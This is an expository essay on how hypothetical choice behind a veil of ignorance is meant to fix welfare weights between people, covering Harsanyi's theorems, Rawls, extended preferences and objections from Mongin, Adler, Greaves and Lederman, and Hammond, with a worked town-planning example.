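# Fixing welfare weights between people by hypothetical choice: Harsanyi, Rawls and norms for AI behaviour

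## Why a norm needs welfare weights, and how hypothetical choice is meant to supply them

A tax reform, a hospital's rule for allocating beds or an instruction to an AI system with several users will often help one person and leave another worse off. Anyone who defends such a measure has to hold, openly or by implication, that the gain is worth the loss. A welfare weight expresses that judgement as a number that multiplies one person's utility before it is added to, or compared with, another person's. From the 1940s onwards the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, and later the philosopher John Rawls, proposed to settle such questions by asking what someone would choose without knowing whose life they would lead.

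Welfare weights are unnecessary when everybody prefers the same arrangement. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that important parts of economics don't require comparing people's utilities, but that questions of equality and distribution do. Many economists have still rejected such comparisons. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes that remark and observes that policy analysts nonetheless commonly assume utilities are comparable and sum them. Some tax theorists instead attach weights directly to people's observable attributes and describe the weights as society's concerns for fairness. Manski objects that this phrase appears to posit some outside party, perhaps a moral philosopher, who supplies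 the weights.

### A utility scale built from lotteries

Suppose a town has a fixed sum to spend and three plans for spending it. Plan P spends it all on what Ana wants, plan R spends it all on what her neighbour Ben wants, and plan Q splits it between the two. Ana prefers P to Q and Q to R. That ranking does not show how much better P is for her than Q.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to use choices between lotteries to measure how much a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose Ana can have either Q for certain or a lottery that yields P with probability p and R otherwise. She takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and Q if p is close to 0. At some value in between, say p = 0.6, she is indifferent. If we assign 1 to P and 0 to R, then Q gets 0.6. *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) builds the whole theory this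 way, using bananas, strawberries and coconuts.

The method works if Ana's preferences satisfy four axioms. She can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and her comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). If she prefers one lottery to another, mixing the same chance of a third into both does not reverse her preference (independence). However good or bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be outweighed (continuity). She then ranks every lottery by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility times its probability. For instance, an even chance of P or Q has an expected utility of 0.8.

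P and R were chosen as endpoints for convenience. Choosing other endpoints would change every utility u to au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Ana's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 could equally be 20, 16 and 10, and the lottery with a 0.6 chance of P would still match Q, since 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. So the scale has no natural zero or unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but measure the same temperatures.

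The change of scale does preserve the proportions between differences. On either scale, the step from R to Q is one and a half times the step from Q to P. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains what such a claim means in terms of behaviour, which makes it possible to test comparisons of gains within one life. The step from R to Q is the larger one exactly if Ana would rather have Q for certain than an even chance of P or R.

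### Ana, Ben and the scale ratio

Ben's answers to the same questions give him utilities of 0 for P, 0.6 for Q and 1 for R. No plan is better than another for both of them, so we can't choose by unanimity. Adding the utilities gives 1 for P, 1.2 for Q and 1 for R, so the compromise, Q, has the highest total.

But Ben's unit was arbitrary, since the numbers 0, 1.2 and 2 represent his preferences equally well. Let the scale ratio r be the number of Ana's units that one of Ben's units counts for. The sums are then 1 for P, 0.6 + 0.6r for Q, and r for R. P has the highest sum when r is below 2/3, Q when r is between 2/3 and 1.5, and R when r is above 1.5.

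| r | P | Q | R | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | P |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Q |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | R |

Ana and Ben have the same preferences in every row. Asking each of them about more lotteries over the plans would not narrow down r, because every positive value of r fits every answer they could give.

Setting r = 1 because each person's best plan scores 1 and worst plan 0 is already a decision about weights, and the ranking it produces can change when a new plan is added. Say someone proposes a plan S, which Ana likes no better than R, but which Ben likes so much that he would swap R for an even chance of S or P. If Ben's scores are rescaled so that S is 1, R drops to 0.5 and Q to 0.3. The sum for Q becomes 0.9, so Q falls behind P, even though neither neighbour has changed their opinion of P or Q.

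The ratio also combines two things that people may want to keep separate, the size of each person's gain and how much that gain counts, because only their product enters the sum. A ratio of 2 could mean that Ben stands to gain twice as much as Ana between the worst plan and the best, with their gains counting equally. It could also mean that their gains are the same size but Ben's count twice as much.

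### Comparing gains and comparing levels

A claim that one person's gain is larger than another's is a unit comparison, while a claim that one person is better off than another is a level comparison. Harsanyi gives the example of deciding which friend should have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. This takes a unit comparison, because what matters is who would enjoy the concert most, not who is happier on the whole.

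Unit comparisons and level comparisons depend on different features of the scales. Adding 5 to all of Ben's utilities raises every plan's sum by 5, so the ranking by sums does not change. But it does change who counts as worse off under P, because Ben moves from 0 to 5 while Ana stays at 1. Utilitarians rank arrangements by the sum of utilities, so they need unit comparisons and can ignore the zero points. Someone who ranks arrangements by how the worst-off person fares needs level comparisons and does not need r.

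Harsanyi adds that anyone who accepts vNM scales and level comparisons must accept unit comparisons too. Two matched levels are enough to fix the unit. For example, suppose Ana is exactly as well off under R as Ben is under P, and exactly as well off under P as Ben is under R. Then the distance from worst plan to best is the same for both, so r is 1.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave a mathematical argument for adding up utilities. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, the aggregation theorem has three premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms. The social ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are overall, also satisfies them. And the social ranking respects unanimity: a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall,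 and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the social ranking.

The proof is short, and applying it to Ana and Ben shows where the weights come from. An outcome in which both fare as well as under their favourite plans has social utility 1, and one in which both fare as badly as under their least favourite plans has social utility 0. Neither outcome is on offer, so the argument assumes that we can recombine people's outcomes in thought. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi did not make this assumption explicit until 1992. P, which puts Ana at her top and Ben at his bottom, has social utility w. R, which does the reverse, has social utility v.

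In the first of two coin tosses, heads brings Q and tails leaves both people at the bottom. In the second, heads gives Ana what she has under Q while Ben stays at the bottom, and tails gives Ben what he has under Q while Ana stays at the bottom. Each person faces the same odds in both tosses and is indifferent between them, so the social ranking must rank the tosses equally.

If the second toss lands heads, Ana gets her share of Q, which she regards as equivalent to a 0.6 chance of her top, and Ben is at the bottom regardless, so heads has social utility 0.6w. By the same reasoning, tails has social utility 0.6v. Half of Q's social utility therefore equals half of 0.6w + 0.6v, so Q's social utility is 0.6w + 0.6v, a weighted sum with w and v as the weights.

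Applying the argument to the outcome in which both are at the top gives w + v = 1, so Q is worth 0.6 whatever the weights are. P ranks highest if w is above 0.6, and R does if w is below 0.4. Since r = v/w, these thresholds correspond to r = 2/3 and r = 1.5, as before.

The premises do not fix the weight w, which represents how good it is, overall, for Ana to have everything she wants and Ben nothing. The theorem takes that judgement from the social ranking it starts with, so it helps only someone who has already made the judgement and wants to rank everything else consistently. For this reason Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi established at most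 the weighted version.

If the units for Ana's and Ben's utilities already include the weights, the weights disappear from the formula and the social ranking follows a plain sum. This only moves r into the choice of units. The economist Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that Harsanyi had not given utilitarianism a proper axiomatic basis. According to Mongin (1994), Sen wanted individual utilities that can be defined independently of the sum, and weights that stay the same. Without independent utilities, "everyone counts equally" is true of any positive weights, given suitable units.

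Adding a principle of impartiality puts everyone on a common scale, but applying it requires the very comparisons that were missing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state one such principle, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. To apply it to Ana and Ben, one must first know which of Ben's situations leaves him as well off as Ana is in hers.

Harsanyi thought that a person who satisfies the postulates acts as if he had made comparisons between people, just as a rational gambler acts as if he had assigned probabilities. Philosophers still dispute this. John Broome read the theorem as assuming such comparisons, Richard Jeffrey thought that one could derive them from a social ranking already judged fair, and Jacob Nebel argued in 2022 that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Nebel. A person who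 starts without a value for r does not get one on any of these readings.

### Ignorance in place of impartiality

Hypothetical choice is meant to supply the missing value. The idea first appeared in Vickrey's *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk* (1945), an article mainly about inferring utility from people's gambles. Vickrey imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, with "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member". According to Mongin's *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001), he gave the idea a single paragraph. Harsanyi reached it independently in 1953, in two pages without symbols. He proposed that a judgement about social welfare is impersonal if the person making it is completely ignorant of his own position, and he equated that ignorance with an equal chance of being in any position. His 1955 article, the source of the aggregation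 theorem, extended the ignorance to the chooser's own tastes.

In *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe Harsanyi's approach as unusual for its time. Arrow and the welfare economists of the period had people rank alternatives that involved no uncertainty, while Harsanyi based social welfare on the new theory of choice under risk.

Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His original position imagines free and equal persons agreeing on principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the veil deprives them of all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their conceptions of the good. Rawls did not let them use probabilities, and he arrived at a special concern for the worst off instead of a sum of utilities.

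All three writers model impartiality as ignorance. Mongin points out that being impartial ordinarily means disregarding facts that are irrelevant to a case, and that Vickrey and Harsanyi replaced disregarding such facts with not knowing them. Harsanyi then moved from not knowing to assuming equal chances. Mongin finds neither step logically compelling and thinks the second is especially easy to attack.

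Hypothetical choice is attractive because it seems to remove the problem of two scales. Each person's preferences over lotteries measure only that person's gains, and no lottery connects Ana's scale to Ben's. But a chooser who may turn out to be either of them has a single set of preferences covering both lives. When she compares a chance of being Ana under P with a chance of being Ben under R, the vNM method, which gives meaning to "a larger gain" within one life, puts Ana's gains and Ben's on one scale. If that comparison makes sense, r can be inferred from her choice.

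To get from there to a verdict on P, Q and R, a user of the procedure has to settle several questions, and most of them can change the winner:

1. What does the chooser compare? She might imagine herself, tastes intact, in Ben's circumstances, or imagine being Ben with Ben's tastes.
2. How do her choices yield a number for r, and do equal chances of being each person amount to equal weights?
3. How much risk should she accept, and does a scale built from gambles measure how well a life goes?
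4. Should she be weighing utilities at all, or should she look first to whoever ends up with least, as Rawls held?
5. If two choosers behind the same veil arrive at different values of r, whose value counts?
6. Could a society's existing norms of fairness supply the weights that the imagined choice leaves open?
7. Does a choice that nobody actually made give Ana, Ben or the designers of an AI system a reason to accept the result?

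## Specifying what the chooser ranks: positions, tastes or whole persons

Vickrey's chooser knows her own tastes but not her income, so she compares only incomes. Harsanyi's chooser knows neither and may turn out to have another person's tastes along with that person's income, so she has to compare combinations of the two.

### A chooser who keeps her tastes

In 1960 Vickrey restated his idea as the problem of a prospective immigrant comparing communities without knowing what income she would earn in each. She treats each community as a lottery in which she is equally likely to get any member's income, and values it by averaging her own vNM utilities for those incomes. If three members earn $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000, she considers what each sum would be worth to her, not what it is worth to the person who earns it now.

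Mongin shows that this yields one ranking for the whole society only if everybody has the same vNM preferences over incomes. A cautious immigrant will favour narrow income differences, while a bolder one may accept wide differences for a higher average. Mongin also doubts that either is making a moral judgement, because an impartial observer should give her own interests the same attention as anyone else's, and the immigrant consults only her own preferences. He suspects that Vickrey overlooked this partly because of a standard assumption in economics, that each further dollar is worth less than the last. Under that assumption, an equal split of a given total maximizes the sum of identical utilities, whichever person's utility function the chooser uses.

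What the chooser ranks matters a lot once people want different things. Suppose Ana wants a swimming pool and Ben wants a library, and both could use whatever the town builds. Behind Vickrey's veil, Ana doesn't know whether she will have her own house and job or Ben's, but she knows she likes to swim. The pool is as good for her in either position, so the veil doesn't change her utilities for the three plans. It doesn't change Ben's either, and he still picks R.

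### A chooser who may acquire someone else's tastes

Harsanyi closed this gap in a footnote to his 1955 article by counting people's tastes as part of the position his observer might occupy. She must therefore rank pairs of the form "state x, as person j", or (x, j) for short. Three plans and two people make six pairs. Ana's ordinary preferences rank the three pairs in which the observer is Ana, and Ben's rank the three in which she is Ben. An extended preference ranks all six together, so it places R as Ben above, below or level with P as Ana.

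Sen's example of two devout believers shows how much Harsanyi requires of the chooser. One is a Muslim, whose religion forbids pork, and the other is a Hindu, whose religion forbids beef. In one state both eat pork, and in the other both eat beef. A chooser who keeps her own tastes and likes both meats equally has no reason to prefer either state. Harsanyi's chooser must consider eating pork as someone who accepts Muslim law, and eating beef as someone who accepts Hindu law, and decide which is worse.

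Comparisons within one life are easier for her. The Muslim would rather eat beef than pork, so she should prefer beef when she imagines being the Muslim, and pork when she imagines being the Hindu. These answers follow what Harsanyi called the principle of acceptance, under which a chooser comparing two states as the same person j adopts j's own preferences. In symbols, she ranks (x, j) at least as high as (y, j) if and only if j ranks x at least as high as y.

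Acceptance settles most of a common scale for Ana and Ben. Anyone who imagines being Ben must rank R above Q and Q above P. If the principle also covers lotteries, she must be indifferent between Q for certain and a 0.6 chance of R with P otherwise, because Ben is. Her scale for Ben's plans then has the same proportions as his own. She still has to decide how large his unit is compared with Ana's, and how well off he is at one point on his scale compared with Ana. Acceptance doesn't settle either question, just as it doesn't settle whether the Muslim with pork is worse off than the Hindu with beef.

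Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumers' sovereignty, in which Ben's interests depend on what Ben wants, not on what other people think is good for him. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, reply that someone can respect another person's choices without sharing their preferences in imagination. In their example, Quinn lets Petra order the meat she prefers in a restaurant, but he would rather be Petra, with her tastes, eating fish than eating meat. Prasanta Pattanaik gave a different argument for the principle in 1968. He thought Quinn could experience Petra's situation only by turning himself into Petra in imagination, so he must value it as she does. Greaves and Lederman grant that Quinn needs to grasp what her life is like, but two people can imagine the same thing and react to it differently. Mongin treats acceptance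 as a stipulation, which plays the same part here as respect for unanimity does in the aggregation theorem.

### What "being Ben" covers

According to Mongin, the second entry in the pair "R, as Ben" could stand for three things. It could name Ben. It could describe traits of his preferences, such as how strongly he dislikes risk. Or it could list the causes of his preferences, such as his wealth, insofar as wealth makes people readier to take risks. Only the name picks out Ben in particular, because someone else might share all the traits or all the causes.

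Harsanyi had the causes in mind, so the chooser compares living under R, subject to the influences that gave Ben his tastes, with living under P, subject to the influences that gave Ana hers. In principle, she can deduce from psychological laws what a person with Ben's history would want and how much satisfaction he would get, so she does not need to empathize with him. Harsanyi conceded that nobody knows such laws well enough. The causal reading appealed to him because it turns comparisons between people into questions of fact, and because he believed it would lead all choosers to the same ranking. Broome and Mongin deny that it would lead to the same ranking.

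### Who is left to do the preferring

Jerome Rothenberg objected in 1961 that the exercise defeats itself. If Ana has to take on Ben's mind to judge his situation, then once she succeeds, Ana is no longer the one judging. If she keeps part of her own mind, she has not fully imagined being Ben.

Mongin thinks the causal reading lets Harsanyi avoid the problem. On that reading, Ana remains herself and asks how she would like living under the influences that shaped somebody else. This assumes that she could have had quite different preferences and still been the same person.

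Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, points out a related difficulty. Whatever influences shaped the chooser, she could not acquire some of the attributes that affect a person's welfare without ceasing to be who she is. He imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to rank a life of Cleopatra against a life of Shakespeare. She could have been richer, or a playwright, or a prisoner. But if the time of a person's birth is essential to who they are, she could not have been born in the first century BC, so she has to rank impossible states of affairs.

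One way out is to have the chooser imagine acquiring only the attributes she could possibly have. Adler replies that the attributes left out may be among those that make a life go well or badly. He regards Mongin's version of the causal reading as a case of this strategy, with a drawback of its own. Suppose Ben has a mild health impairment that he would rather be without but that doesn't influence how he ranks anything. A chooser who imagines only the causes of Ben's preferences would leave it out. Imagining only what each life feels like from the inside doesn't help either, because the chooser could not then distinguish Shakespeare from Adler's invented "Fakespeare", who has all of Shakespeare's experiences, including the belief that his plays are good, but whose plays are junk.

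Adler also objects that Sue Dean may prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how well it goes, a problem that would remain even if she could become anyone. If five people have incomes from $20,000 to $100,000, a strictly impartial chooser doesn't mind whether she is the poorest or the richest of them, because the same people have the same incomes either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the poorest and the richest are equally well off. Similarly, a chooser who wants wrongdoers to suffer might prefer being a punished criminal to being one who got away. Harsanyi's procedure therefore needs a chooser who is self-interested about whichever life she is imagining, and Adler believes that nobody has yet defined that restriction without relying on some notion of well-being.

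### From empathy to sympathy

Harsanyi described the chooser's task as "imaginative empathy". Empathy means taking up another person's point of view, which one can do without wishing them well. Sympathy is concern for a person for their own sake. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, on whom Adler draws, illustrates the difference with a child about to fall down a well. An onlooker with empathy may imagine the child's fear and remain indifferent, or even enjoy it, whereas an onlooker with sympathy wants the child to be safe.

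Adler proposes replacing the empathetic chooser with a sympathetic spectator. To compare two states of the same person, the spectator asks which she would prefer if she cared only about that person. Sue Dean can prefer, for Cleopatra's sake, that Cleopatra die of a snakebite rather than spend her life in a Roman prison. She doesn't have to picture herself in Egypt, so it doesn't matter when she was born.

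Nobody can care only about Ana and only about Ben at the same time, so Adler treats comparisons between two people differently. The spectator judges directly whether Ana in one state is at least as well off as Ben in another.

This gives up the feature that made hypothetical choice attractive as a source for r, because Adler's spectator never faces a gamble over who she will be. Adler suggests two substitutes. The spectator can judge directly which of two gains is larger, or she can consider lotteries out of concern for Ana alone, then out of concern for Ben alone, and use her judgements about who is better off to join the two scales.

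Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, objects that Adler's model can establish only who is better off, not by how much. Joining the scales would answer that objection for anyone who accepts that lottery preferences measure the size of gains, which Adler leaves open. But on either method, the comparison comes from the spectator's own judgement. If she had no view about how Ana's welfare compares with Ben's, caring about each of them in turn would not give her one.

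Sympathy also loosens the principle of acceptance, because a person who cares about Ben may think that he undervalues his health and prefer, for his sake, that the town build the pool. Adler allows this, but offers a stricter version for readers who dislike paternalism, in which Ben's self-interested preferences always settle what is better for him. Gandjour adds that a sympathetic observer need not form any view of what Ben thinks or feels, since his objective situation may be enough to move her.

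### Whether extended preferences make sense

Greaves and Lederman think the move from preference to judgement is unnecessary. It is also a problem for anyone who hoped to explain welfare by what people prefer, because a belief that Ana is better off than Ben is not a preference.

They agree that "Ana is Ben" describes nothing possible. To show that a preference for being Ben has a different content, they borrow two examples from the philosophy of belief. John Perry described noticing in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar, without realizing that it was him. He straightened the sack in his cart only when he realized "I am making a mess". David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson is not Hume, so we cannot express his delusion about himself as a belief about the man named Heimson.

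Philosophers have to make sense of such beliefs anyway, and Greaves and Lederman argue that whatever account philosophers give will also work for preferences. In the account Greaves and Lederman use for illustration, the object of a preference is a centred world, a possible world together with one individual in it. "R, as Ben" then consists of a perfectly possible world, in which the town builds the library, and Ben as the individual. Ana's ordinary preferences are a special case in which the individual is always Ana.

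On this account, the chooser doesn't need a veil to have extended preferences. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve had suggested asking what someone with severe amnesia would prefer to discover about who she is. Greaves and Lederman think the amnesia is unnecessary, because people can prefer what they know to be false. For example, a patient can prefer to be cured while knowing that she will stay ill.

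Adler had already argued against a proposal of this kind. He said that someone who knows who she is can entertain "I am Cleopatra" only as fiction, and that what people like in fiction is a poor guide to what is good for anyone. For example, Sue Dean might prefer, as a story, a life in which she becomes an addict and is killed just as she resolves to quit. If she didn't know who she was, she could treat the scenario as something that might be true, but she would also lose information about how she came by her own preferences, which would make them less well informed.

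The example of the patient answers the charge of incoherence, but it is weaker evidence that wishes about being someone else are steady or well informed enough to base a measurement on. Ana's choices can reveal her preferences among P, Q and R, which is how the lottery method gave her utilities a meaning. Nobody ever gets to choose whether to be Ana or Ben, so for extended preferences we have to rely on the chooser's own report of what she would want.

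### Three ways to go wrong

In their main objection, Greaves and Lederman grant that extended preferences are coherent but ask whether such preferences could rescue the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being. On this theory, a life goes better for someone the more it satisfies the preferences they would have if they were self-interested, informed and rational. The theory easily explains why R is better for Ben than P, but it has trouble explaining how Ben under R could be better or worse off than Ana under P. Extended preferences were meant to explain such comparisons.

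Such a theory should respect each person's preferences about their own life. It should also respect unanimity: if everybody strictly prefers one life to another, it is the better life. These requirements can conflict. Suppose Ana would rather live in a town with a pool than one with a library, whether she lived as herself or as Ben, and Ben would rather have the library, whether he lived as himself or as Ana. Both also think that obsession spoils a pleasure, so it is better to be Ben if the town builds a pool and Ana if it builds a library.

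| | Ana's ranking of lives | Ben's ranking of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Ben with the pool | Ana with the library |
| | Ana with the pool | Ben with the library |
| | Ana with the library | Ben with the pool |
| Worst | Ben with the library | Ana with the pool |

Ana with the pool is better off than Ana with the library, because Ana prefers the pool for herself. Ana with the library is better off than Ben with the library, because both of them think so. Ben with the library is better off than Ben with the pool, because Ben prefers the library for himself. Ben with the pool is better off than Ana with the pool, again because both of them think so, which makes the ranking circular.

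The principle of acceptance would rule this out. Ana violates it when she ranks Ben with the pool above Ben with the library, and Ben violates it when he ranks Ana's two lives against her wishes. So Greaves and Lederman look for an interpretation of "informed and rational" under which people would obey the principle. They find problems with each candidate, which results in a trilemma.

If being informed and rational means only having the facts right and the preferences consistent, then acceptance is false. In an example that Greaves and Lederman take from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement above earnings, and Neil does the opposite. Olga might prefer being an academic with a banker's tastes to being a banker with those tastes, because she thinks so little of the tastes that she would rather they went unsatisfied. She has made no mistake of fact or logic. But a theory built on preferences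 like hers, if it respects unanimity and avoids cycles, will sometimes have to override what people want for themselves. It may have to count Neil as better off in a university, although he would rather be in a bank.

We might therefore also require an informed and rational person to know which lives are better and never to rank a worse life above a better one. Acceptance then follows. Ben prefers the library, so he is better off with it, and no informed and rational person will rank his life without it higher.

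The trouble comes when we compare different people's lives. Ana under P is better off than Ben under R only if every informed and rational person agrees that she is. If two of them disagree, neither life is better, and the two are not equally good. Greaves and Lederman imagine one such person who thinks education makes a life worse. Because of her, a person with more education is no better off than someone else whose life is the same except for having less. A whole country will also contain dissenters about health, pleasure and achievement, so most comparisons between people will be undefined.

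The gaps close if we require informed and rational preferences to match exactly the facts about which lives are better. Everyone then has the same idealized ranking. But what Robert would prefer under ideal conditions depends on Sarah, since he does not count as fully informed and rational until the two of them agree. If Sarah had never existed, his ideal preferences might have been different, even if he has no feelings about her. Greaves and Lederman call this holism.

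They also find the account ungrounded. On it, one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. They compare this to a theory that 1 + 1 equals 2 because a rational agent believes it does, where being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic.

### What a defender can answer

Someone who uses hypothetical choice to set a norm can accept the first result more easily than a theorist of well-being can, because she doesn't have to prove that every rational person obeys the principle of acceptance. She can make the principle a rule of the procedure, on the ethical ground that Ben should have the final say about his own life, and disregard Olga's low opinion of bankers' tastes. Sen defended the principle on similar ethical grounds. Greaves and Lederman reply that such a defence does not make the principle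 true. That is a fair objection if extended preferences are supposed to explain what welfare is, but a weaker one if the principle is a rule for making decisions. Adler, by contrast, accepts that what is good for people can sometimes differ from what they want for themselves.

Undefined comparisons are harder to avoid, because Ana and Ben can both obey acceptance and still disagree about which of them is better off. Adler sets out a Pooling Rule that allows comparisons to be undefined. Under this rule, one life is at least as good as another if and only if every spectator ranks it so. He thinks one could argue that if facts about welfare consist in the agreement of idealized spectators, there should be no fact where they disagree.

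Incomplete comparisons may also be enough for a decision. If every spectator put r between 0.7 and 1.4, Q would have the largest sum for all of them, and the town could build the small pool and the small library without settling on one value. If even one spectator put r at 2, they would no longer all agree on Q. Whether incomplete comparisons are enough therefore depends on how much informed people disagree, and Greaves and Lederman expect them to disagree a lot.

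Adler has a reply to the charge of circularity, which he developed for his own account, in which well-being depends on people's judgements about well-being. He notes that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, and that philosophers do not usually think the repetition of "red" makes this explanation worthless. The comparison works as long as we can identify a normal observer without first knowing which things are red. Adler's spectators meet that condition if they need only good information and clear thinking to qualify. But then nothing guarantees that they will agree, and the gaps return. If we guarantee agreement by definition, as the exact match between preference and betterness does, we face the arithmetic example again.

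Greaves and Lederman conclude that defenders of the preference-satisfaction theory should find another basis for comparing people's welfare, and they sketch two. One compares people by the position of an outcome in each person's own ranking. For the town's three plans, this makes Ana under P as well off as Ben under R and sets r at 1, much as scoring everyone's best plan 1 and worst plan 0 did. The other takes it as a basic fact that some people want things more strongly than others do, as when one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does. Greaves and Lederman think this second idea deserves more attention than it has had. If such facts exist and we can discover them, r follows from how much more Ben wants the library than Ana wants the pool, and nobody has to imagine being someone else.

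## Reading the weights off an equal-chance choice

Suppose someone can rank all six combinations of a plan and a person, and lotteries over them. Harsanyi argued that if she has an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, she will rank the plans by the average of Ana's and Ben's utilities. Economists call this the impartial observer theorem. It derives the social ranking from one person's choices between lives, whereas Harsanyi's aggregation theorem starts with a social ranking that somebody already holds. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark notes that both theorems take a single set of individual preferences as given. Neither implies how the weights would change if Ben's preferences changed, for example if he took up swimming.

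### Four assumptions

Harsanyi's formal exposition of 1977 may give the impression that three assumptions are enough. Mongin shows that the result needs a fourth, which he calls uniformity. In his reconstruction every member of society takes a turn as the observer, so Ana and Ben both do. The assumptions are:

1. vNM rationality: each observer's extended preferences cover all lotteries over pairs such as "R, as Ben", and satisfy the vNM axioms.
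2. Equal chance: an observer judges one plan morally better than another if and only if she would rather have an equal chance of being each person under the first plan than under the second.
3. Consideration of others: each observer follows Harsanyi's principle of acceptance when she compares two plans as the same person.
4. Uniformity: all observers have the same extended preferences.

The equal-chance choice connects Ana's extended preferences, which concern lives she might lead, with her moral preferences, which concern plans for the town. If she would prefer an even chance of being either neighbour under R to the same chance under P, then as an observer she may judge R the better plan, even though she still wants P as a resident.

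The lotteries in the first assumption also mix two kinds of chance. Grant, Kajii, Polak and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, call them identity lotteries and outcome lotteries. An identity lottery is over "accidents of birth", and the observer faces it as herself. An outcome lottery is over the "life chances" of the people she imagines becoming, such as a 0.6 chance for Ben that the town builds his library. Harsanyi's observer multiplies the two probabilities and considers only the product.

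### From the assumptions to an average

The proof takes five steps. Let Ana be the first observer.

1. By vNM rationality, there is a function v that gives each of the six pairs a number, such that Ana ranks lotteries over the pairs by their expected v.
2. An equal chance of being either person under plan x therefore has the value ½v(x, Ana) + ½v(x, Ben).
3. By consideration of others, v(x, Ana) orders the plans as Ana does for herself, and v(x, Ben) orders them as Ben does. So they are utility functions for Ana and Ben, and we can write them as a(x) and b(x).
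4. By equal chance, Ana's moral ranking of the plans follows the values in step 2, which means that W(x) = ½a(x) + ½b(x) represents it.
5. By uniformity, the same v represents Ben's extended preferences when he is the observer. He therefore arrives at the same W, and the two of them agree on the moral ranking.

With n people, each utility gets a weight of 1/n. Without uniformity, the first four steps still hold for each observer separately, but Ana's average may rank the plans differently from Ben's.

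The addition in step 2 comes entirely from the vNM axioms, and the weights of one half entirely from the equal chance. Mongin thinks that adopting those axioms largely amounts to assuming the additive form of the rule. He finds it less obvious to base a moral judgement on comparisons between lives while deferring to each person about their own.

In this bare version, consideration of others applies to the plans but not to lotteries over them, so step 3 guarantees only that a(x) puts Q somewhere between R and P, not at 0.6. Mongin notes that Weymark's version of the theorem and a later one by Edi Karni and Weymark include lotteries from the start.

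With lotteries included, we can choose the unit of v so that a(x) rises by 1 from R, Ana's worst plan, to P, her best. The scale ratio r is then the positive amount by which b(x) rises from P to R. Apart from a constant, W is half the sums we calculated at the start for that value of r. The five steps prove that the observer's moral ranking follows these sums for some value of r, but they do not determine that value.

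### Stretching one person's scale

Pattanaik raised this problem in 1968, and the economist Peter Hammond restates it in *Extending the Original Position* (2013). Hammond first gives everyone a utility of 0 for never existing, which fixes the zero of each person's scale and lets him compare populations of different sizes. This choice does not fix the units. Stretching one person's scale leaves the rule in the form Harsanyi wanted but may change how it ranks the plans. Hammond concludes that Harsanyi's argument has not settled the ranking for even one observer, let alone the same ranking for all of them.

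Hammond shows that, for any finite set of options, we can make any individual a dictator by multiplying everyone else's utilities by small enough numbers. The social ranking then follows the dictator's preferences, and other people's preferences count only where the dictator is indifferent.

Suppose, for example, that a donor offers to pay for most of a swimming pool. The town can now choose plan T, which is as good for Ana as P and almost as good for Ben as R. It scores 1 for her and 0.99 for him.

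| r | P | Q | R | T | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.99 | T |
| 10 | 1 | 6.6 | 10 | 10.9 | T |
| 1,000 | 1 | 600.6 | 1,000 | 991 | R |

T wins when r is below 100. Above 100, the town turns the donor down and leaves Ana with the plan she likes least, to spare Ben a loss of one hundredth of the gap between his best and worst of the original three plans. At 1,000, ranking the four plans by their sums gives Ben's own ranking.

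An observer with r = 1,000 satisfies all of Mongin's assumptions. Her preferences over lotteries are consistent, she defers to Ana about Ana's life and to Ben about Ben's, and she gives herself an equal chance of being either. If all the other observers agree with her, uniformity holds as well. Harsanyi's observer does have a definite value of r, as his defenders might reply, because she already has preferences over all lotteries between lives. But that value is part of what the theorem assumes about her. Pattanaik's objection is that we can't work out r from what Ana and Ben each want and the observer's equal chance of being either.

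As in the aggregation theorem, the weights also depend on the choice of units. Mongin notes that rescaling people's utilities unevenly gives weights other than 1/n. If r is 2, for instance, someone who measures both neighbours' utilities from 0 to 1 would describe the observer as giving Ben's utility double weight, even though the observer gives herself an equal chance of being either neighbour.

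### Letting the chooser compare odds

Hammond deals with Pattanaik's objection by asking the chooser for more preferences. Besides the position with even odds, he considers "biased" original positions, in which she is more likely to become one person than another. He also lets her choose between positions with different odds, and calls this an extended original position.

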